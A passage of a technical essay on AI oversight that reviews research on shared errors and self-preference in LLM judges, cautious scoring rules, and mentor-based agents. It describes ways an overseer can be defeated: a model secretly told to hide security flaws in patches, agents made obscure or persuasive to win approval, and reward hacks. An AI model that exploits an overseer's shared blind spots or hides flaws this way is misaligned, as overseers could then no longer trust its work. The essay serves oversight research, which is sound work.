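Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42.

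Nine models acted as judges and decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real accuracy, since a good judge resembles other accurate models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

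They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement there by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6.

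Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those related to the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge. An overseer with this fault would hold back an agent that had learned something the overseer didn't know.

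More recent models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers checked each choice against a reference label. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

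These three studies use known answers or reference labels, so they can separate shared mistakes from real quality. But they concern finished answers, and their figures can't directly replace r in the model. The first measures how judges' scores vary with similarity, the second counts matching wrong answers, and the third correlates right-or-wrong verdicts.

### Shared errors in forecasts

The available evidence on forecasts concerns public events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

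This figure overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 50% chance of happening, and their forecasts differ from 50% only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes add a shared variance of 0.25 to their errors, and each forecaster's own noise adds 0.01. Their errors would correlate at 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though the forecasters share no mistake in judgment.

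All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. An overseer with a similar bias would do harm only if it overrated some repairs more than others.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compares forecasts directly and finds that the strongest standard models give closely correlated predictions. Some of this agreement may reflect accuracy, since good forecasters should give similar probabilities. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace in a group, because its forecasts differed most from the others'. Neither study asked models to forecast the value of an agent's next action.

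### Do judges favour their own work?

A judge can also score its own model's output higher than it deserves, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that on hard questions, a judge may also choose its own wrong answer through ordinary error. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong one from another model.

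Studies that control for quality disagree on whether LLM judges favour their own or related models' outputs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges' preferences with human labels and with the preferences of six unrelated judges, and finds that most judges favour related models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference among ten judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections far above other models', but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares 20 judges with a null baseline and finds that 8 favoured their own outputs, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither.

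Studies of agents' work are equally mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four judges score complete conversations with dissatisfied customers, and each gave the largest advantage to its own model family. But this measure relies on the judges' relative scores, without known right answers to check them against. In *PADMÉ* (2026), one judge was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on its own runs than on other models' runs, while two others were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate on their own. The researchers attribute these gaps mainly to some models' runs being harder to judge.

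*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a foresight reward. Ten models rated how correct or risky an action was, both when it was presented in a new conversation as something the user had supplied and when it was presented as part of the model's own earlier output. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own, even though its quality was the same.

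In one test, models wrote patches for software problems and then rated them, in effect forecasting whether each patch would pass its tests. When the models rated patches in a new conversation, a passing patch had a 99% chance of outranking a failing one. When the patch appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output, the chance fell to 89–92%, mainly because the models overrated failing patches. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably reduce it.

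An overseer can avoid this bias by scoring every proposal in a new conversation. But that doesn't change what the base model has learned, so the overseer would still recommend clearing the cache.

### Why Test-driven Development succeeded with one model

MONA's Test-driven Development experiment seems to show that an overseer can be good enough even when it is the same model as the agent. The same version of Gemini 1.5 Flash acted as the agent and judged the agent's tests, yet the agent's programs improved on separate tests during one-step training. Several features of the set-up limited the harm from shared errors.

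The prompt told only the agent to be a bad programmer, so the judge had no reason to share the resulting mistakes. In terms of the model, this lowered r. An agent that does its best makes fewer mistakes, but its judge probably shares a larger fraction of them.

The judge also calculated each correct output itself, so a wrong test had to match that calculation, not just look plausible.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems, in a format that kept it from reasoning before it answered. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, down from 72%, and training on these stricter verdicts did not raise that rate. Merely asking it to recompute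 the answer did not help.

This remedy works only if the judge's own answer is right. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could reason and the agent could not, so the judge's answers were better. If both reach the same wrong answer independently, the judge will still accept it.

The program's reward came from running it, so the judge's opinion of the program didn't affect that reward. But running the code can't reveal a misunderstanding that is also in the agent's tests. Suppose a problem asks for a program that recognises isosceles triangles, and the agent wrongly believes that these have exactly two equal sides. It might write a test that expects "False" for a triangle with three equal sides, then write a program to match. A judge with the same belief would approve the test, and the program would pass it.

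The separate tests might not reveal such an error either, because Farquhar and colleagues had a related model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write test cases and solutions for the problems. They also dropped problems where 20 solutions from the model disagreed too much. This removed ambiguous problems, as intended, but kept any that the model consistently misunderstood.

The improvement is still evidence that a model can supervise a copy of itself on a narrow, easily checked task, but it is much weaker evidence that such an overseer can forecast the value of a step that neither copy understands.

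### Choosing a more independent overseer

The obvious remedy is to use another developer's model as the overseer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models as checkers of finished answers to questions with known solutions. It measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If an agent is right half the time and 70% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the benefit is 20 percentage points.

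On average, checking helped most when a model checked answers from another family and least when it checked its own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted. Strong models may have gained so little from checking themselves partly because they already check their work while solving a problem, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its outputs.

A different developer is no guarantee, however. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Using several judges adds less than their number suggests. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

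n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

separate judges. For the three models with a correlation of 0.56, this is 1.4.

Training can also produce mistakes that mislead models from several developers. After Zhou trained his Qwen model on its own verdicts, judges built on Llama and Gemma accepted more of its wrong answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to score well with one judge also scored highly on benchmarks that use other strong models as judges.

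Weaker models err more independently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models chose the right response about 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading models. Suppose a weak overseer's errors are three times as large as the agent's and correlate with them at 0.07. At first the overseer overrates the agent's favourite action by only 0.07 × 2.5 × 3, or about 0.5. Once training selects for the overseer's errors, this rises to 2.5 × 3, or 7.5. A weak model is therefore more useful as an additional check than as the only overseer.

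Developers could also give the overseer different training data. A little extra training on the same base model probably isn't enough. Two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from one Qwen model with different random seeds still had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Goel and colleagues found that strong models learned more from a weaker supervisor's labels when the two models' mistakes differed more, though these were also tasks with known answers. None of these studies measured how new training data affect forecasts of how well an agent's actions will turn out.

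Giving the overseer different information may help more, because it can make the overseer's errors smaller even if they remain correlated with the agent's. When r is 0.6, an overseer that halves its errors overrates the agent's favourite action by 0.75 instead of 1.5. In the failing build example, the overseer could read the project's repair history and see that clearing the cache had never fixed this fault. The overseer could also write down which action it would choose, and why, before reading the agent's proposal, much as Zhou's judge committed to an answer first.

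People can check a sample of the remaining cases. *X-Coder* (2026) does this with synthetic programming tasks, using votes by models from different families to reduce shared errors and a human audit to measure those that remain. The sample has to include actions that both the agent and the overseer rated highly, because a shared error causes no disagreement. If 3% of the overseer's approvals rest on such errors, an audit of 100 randomly chosen approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one.

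The auditors may make the same mistakes, since models learn from what people write. In Spiro's data, human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release varied by subject in much the same way as the models' biases. This evidence is weak because it covers only five subjects and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. Still, an engineer who has read the same forum posts might well approve of clearing the cache too. It is safer for the engineer to clear the cache in a copy of the project and check whether the fault remains, as long as the result is not used in the agent's reward.

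## Scoring actions the overseer cannot foresee

Even an overseer that shares none of the agent's mistakes can misjudge an action it doesn't understand. In the best-known example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

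If those commentators had been AlphaGo's overseers, they would have given Move 37 a low score, and one-step training would have taught the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move hard or even impossible to learn.

AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Most tasks have no exact definition of success. When an agent repairing software does something baffling, the action may be brilliant, useless or part of a reward hack. The overseer still has to score it, but Farquhar and colleagues don't assume that people can tell which it is, or even notice that they need to ask.

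### Five ways to choose the number

Suppose an agent can choose between two repairs for a failing build. The overseer forecasts a value of 3 for the familiar repair, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a value of 4 for the unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 3. The agent can also hand the build over to an engineer, a safe default worth 1.

| Rule for unclear actions | Familiar repair | Unfamiliar repair |
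|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 3 | 4 |
| Best guess minus one standard deviation | 2.5 | 1 |
| Fixed neutral score of 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score of the safe default | 3 | 1 |
| Best guess plus one standard deviation | 3.5 | 7 |

With a penalty of *k* standard deviations, the familiar repair scores higher when *k* exceeds 0.4, because 3 − 0.5*k* is then greater than 4 − 3*k*.

Scoring actions by the overseer's best guess gives the highest value on average if the forecasts are right on average, including for the actions that training selects. But the risk can be large when the overseer repeats the same error. Over 100 builds, the unfamiliar repair is expected to earn 400 points in total. The standard deviation of that total is 30 if the overseer's errors are independent from build to build, but 300 if the overseer has misunderstood this kind of repair and makes the same error every time.

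Because of the optimizer's curse, a penalty that works when the agent has a few options can fail when it has many. Suppose the agent can try ten unfamiliar repairs, each really worth 2, and the overseer's forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest forecast will be about 6.6 on average, and the familiar repair beats that only if *k* is above about 1.4. With 1,000 unfamiliar repairs, *k* has to be above about 3.5.

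A large penalty teaches the agent to avoid anything new. At *k* = 1, an unfamiliar repair with a standard deviation of 3 needs a forecast above 5.5 to win. Since the agent rarely tries such repairs, the overseer sees few examples and stays just as uncertain. Move 37 would have scored poorly even without the penalty, because the commentators' best guess was that it was bad.

In difficult situations, a fixed neutral score can reward the agent for being obscure. If the neutral score is 2 and the best familiar repair would score only 1, the agent learns to do something obscure instead. It can also learn to make poor work hard to follow, because an action that would score 0 if the overseer understood it now scores 2.

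Giving an obscure action the safe default's score avoids the first problem, since the action never scores higher than handing the build over. The designer can subtract a little from that score so that the agent hands the build over when the two would otherwise tie. The agent still learns nothing that the overseer doesn't understand. The rule also works only if the default is safe, and stopping halfway through moving a database, for example, may be the worst option.

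A bonus for uncertainty rewards the agent for choosing actions the overseer doesn't understand. With a bonus of one standard deviation, an unfamiliar repair with a forecast of 1 scores 4, which beats the familiar repair's 3.5. Such a bonus might have let AlphaGo learn Move 37, but it would also have rewarded many blunders that looked equally puzzling. Bonuses make more sense in ordinary reinforcement learning, where trying an action reveals its value and reduces the uncertainty. In one-step training, the bonus lasts until the overseer understands the action, so the agent has an incentive to prevent that.

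### Adjusting the caution as results come in

The right penalty is hard to choose in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts it while the agent works. The designer names a baseline action *a*₀ for every state, such as handing over to a person. The agent gives each action a score U, and several overseers, which may be weaker models, give it scores q₁, q₂ and so on. The system then picks the action with the highest

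U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The sum measures how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. After each action, the system receives a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1 (full harm) and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the tolerated rate of harm and η is the step size. With a tolerated rate of 5%, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

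Above some threshold λ̄, the penalty outweighs any advantage an action could have, so the system always picks the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline does no harm, so λ can't rise much above this threshold. This limits how far the harm can exceed the target. After *n* actions, starting from λ₀, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

For example, if λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 points after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

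But it requires every overseer panel to notice some difference between the baseline and each alternative. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no value of λ will stop it. The penalty also ignores the direction of the difference, so it penalises an action that every overseer considers much better than the baseline as heavily as one they consider much worse.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, each with a different amount of effort. The patch written with the least effort was the baseline. For about half the problems, Sonnet had a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

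| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers' judgment seems to have added little. Suppose someone ignored the overseers, chose the most thorough patch for a random 9% of problems and used the baseline for the rest. Based on the table, they would expect to choose flawed patches 5% of the time and solve 13.5% of the problems. The method solved 14.3%, or two or three more problems out of 300.

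In a simpler version of the experiment, a stricter target also made the system fall back on the baseline more often: for 66% of problems when the target was 5%, compared with 21% when it was 20%. Caution had a smaller downside in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a target of 10% cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and lowered the average reward from 54 to 49.

The benefit of adjusting the penalty was clearest in a small grid world where the danger changed with the seasons. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with a fixed one, at almost equal rates of harm. The fixed penalty made the agent wait even in winter, when there was little to harm.

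Overman and Bayati use their method to choose actions, not to train an agent. Using it in MONA would bring observed results back into the reward, although only through λ. Harm that nobody detects would lower λ and make the overseer less cautious. Overman and Bayati also point out that the method is a poor safeguard against rare disasters, because it controls an average rate.

### Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

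The agent itself can also plan cautiously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then picks the plan whose worst expected result among those models is best.

Suppose the unfamiliar repair is worth 6, 2 and −2 under three models with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively, so its expected value is 4. The familiar repair is worth 3 under all three. With β at 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models. The unfamiliar repair is worth as little as 2 under those, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

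Such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than its own pessimistic plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

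They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if the designers can't describe the event. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible model of the world that matches the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. No past observation contradicts this model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero.

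This protects against unknown disasters, but it would also block an unprecedented brilliant move. The agent can still improve on its mentor by using familiar actions better. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by coin toss and one yields twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one. The calculations are infeasible for all but very simple sets of models.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a plan is dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. When a proposal is hard to understand, it may therefore be safer to ask the overseer what they would do than to ask how good the proposal is.

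Developers often penalise an agent for moving too far from a model that imitates the trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this can fail in new situations. A good imitator that has never seen a situation can't rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability. The agent can then take them with little penalty. Adding training data reduces this problem only very slowly, because simple new situations keep arising. In the paper's experiment, a language model showed bad but not catastrophic behaviour of this kind. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but it too is infeasible to compute, so it couldn't be tested.

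*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no method can guarantee the right choice. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) considered only the chance of avoiding disaster. That chance is the product of the chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

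Plaut and colleagues add ordinary rewards. Their agent applies what it has learned to similar situations and asks the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. In their performance guarantee, Cohen and Hutter compare them from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent already in Hell would satisfy the guarantee, since the mentor couldn't do any better there.

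The new guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes *n* dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 4 million times as many when *n* is 10.

Agents also don't always know when to ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent playing a video game could ask an expert when it was less confident than usual. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely, but it often asked only after making a mistake, and then asked repeatedly. An overseer that relies on its own sense of uncertainty could have the same problem. Checking whether an ensemble of forecasters disagrees doesn't solve this if they all share the error.

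### When to investigate before scoring

An overseer that knows it is uncertain can try to find out more. In the example with forecasts of 3 and 4, suppose an investigation would reveal the unfamiliar repair's true value. The overseer could then favour the unfamiliar repair if it turned out to be worth more than 3, and the familiar one otherwise. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the average gain over simply using the best guess is

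sφ(d/s) − dΦ(−d/s)

where *d* is the gap between the two forecasts, here 1, and *s* is the standard deviation of the change that the investigation will make to the forecast. A complete answer has *s* = 3 and is worth 0.76 points per build. An investigation that only reduces the uncertainty from 3 to 2 is already worth 0.48, and one that reduces it to 1 is worth 0.70.

The investigation is worth doing if it uses resources worth fewer points than this gain times the number of builds in which the agent will face the same choice. If a complete answer takes resources worth 50 points, the agent must face the choice in at least 66 builds. A cautious overseer gains more, 1.76 points per build, because without the investigation it would have chosen the familiar repair and got only 3. For that overseer, the same investigation is worth doing if the choice will come up in at least 29 builds.

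The overseer needn't investigate everything. If the standard deviation for the unfamiliar repair were 0.5 instead of 3, a complete answer would be worth only 0.004 points. But an apparent blunder can be worth investigating. With a forecast of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a complete answer is worth 0.45 points per build. An overseer that was sure the repair was a blunder would see no reason to check.

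The easiest way for the overseer to investigate an action is to look at the state immediately after it. This wouldn't have helped with Move 37, since all the commentators could see the board. The overseer can look further ahead by running a research project. They would learn even more by trying the action out, but under MONA the result can't count towards approval.

The agent can also explain its plan. In their post on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent limited to strategies that make sense to people can still use ones people wouldn't have thought of. It might work at a speed or scale that people can't, or invent a strategy and explain why it should succeed. One reader wondered whether a well-meaning superhuman agent would constantly enter situations unlike any that people have experienced. If so, the overseer would face unfamiliar actions at almost every step, and whether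 MONA is practical could depend on how much effort it takes to investigate them.

### Persuasive explanations and opaque markets

One objection to relying on explanations is that training will reward the agent for being persuasive. Suppose half of an agent's unfamiliar proposals are good, and it gives a convincing explanation for 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A proposal with a convincing explanation then has a 75% chance of being good. If training teaches the agent to explain bad proposals just as convincingly, that chance falls to 50%, and a convincing explanation is no longer evidence that the proposal is good. An overseer that still assumes 75% will overrate every bad proposal that has a convincing explanation.

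The MONA paper acknowledges this risk but considers single-step hacks the lesser danger. It proves that, under its assumptions, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the approval for its present action but not later states or rewards. The agent may therefore learn to oversell a repair, but training gives it no reason to use one step to set up a deception in a later one. The overseer can limit overselling by giving credit only for claims it has checked. For example, if the agent says a certain file causes the fault, an engineer can read the file.

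A prediction market has the opposite weakness. It gives a price without a reason, and the price may include the gains from a reward hack, as in the loan example. When a reader of the post objected that nobody might understand why the traders were right, one of the authors agreed that with a market, we can no longer say that individual people understand the agent's strategy. The paper responds that the plan must still make sense to the predictor, even if the overseer can't follow it.

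A research team is better in this respect because it can write down why it expects an action to help. An overseer could combine the two by using market prices only to choose which puzzling actions to research, then crediting only the benefits that the researchers can explain. If a price is high because traders expect a hack, the researchers would then look for that hack.
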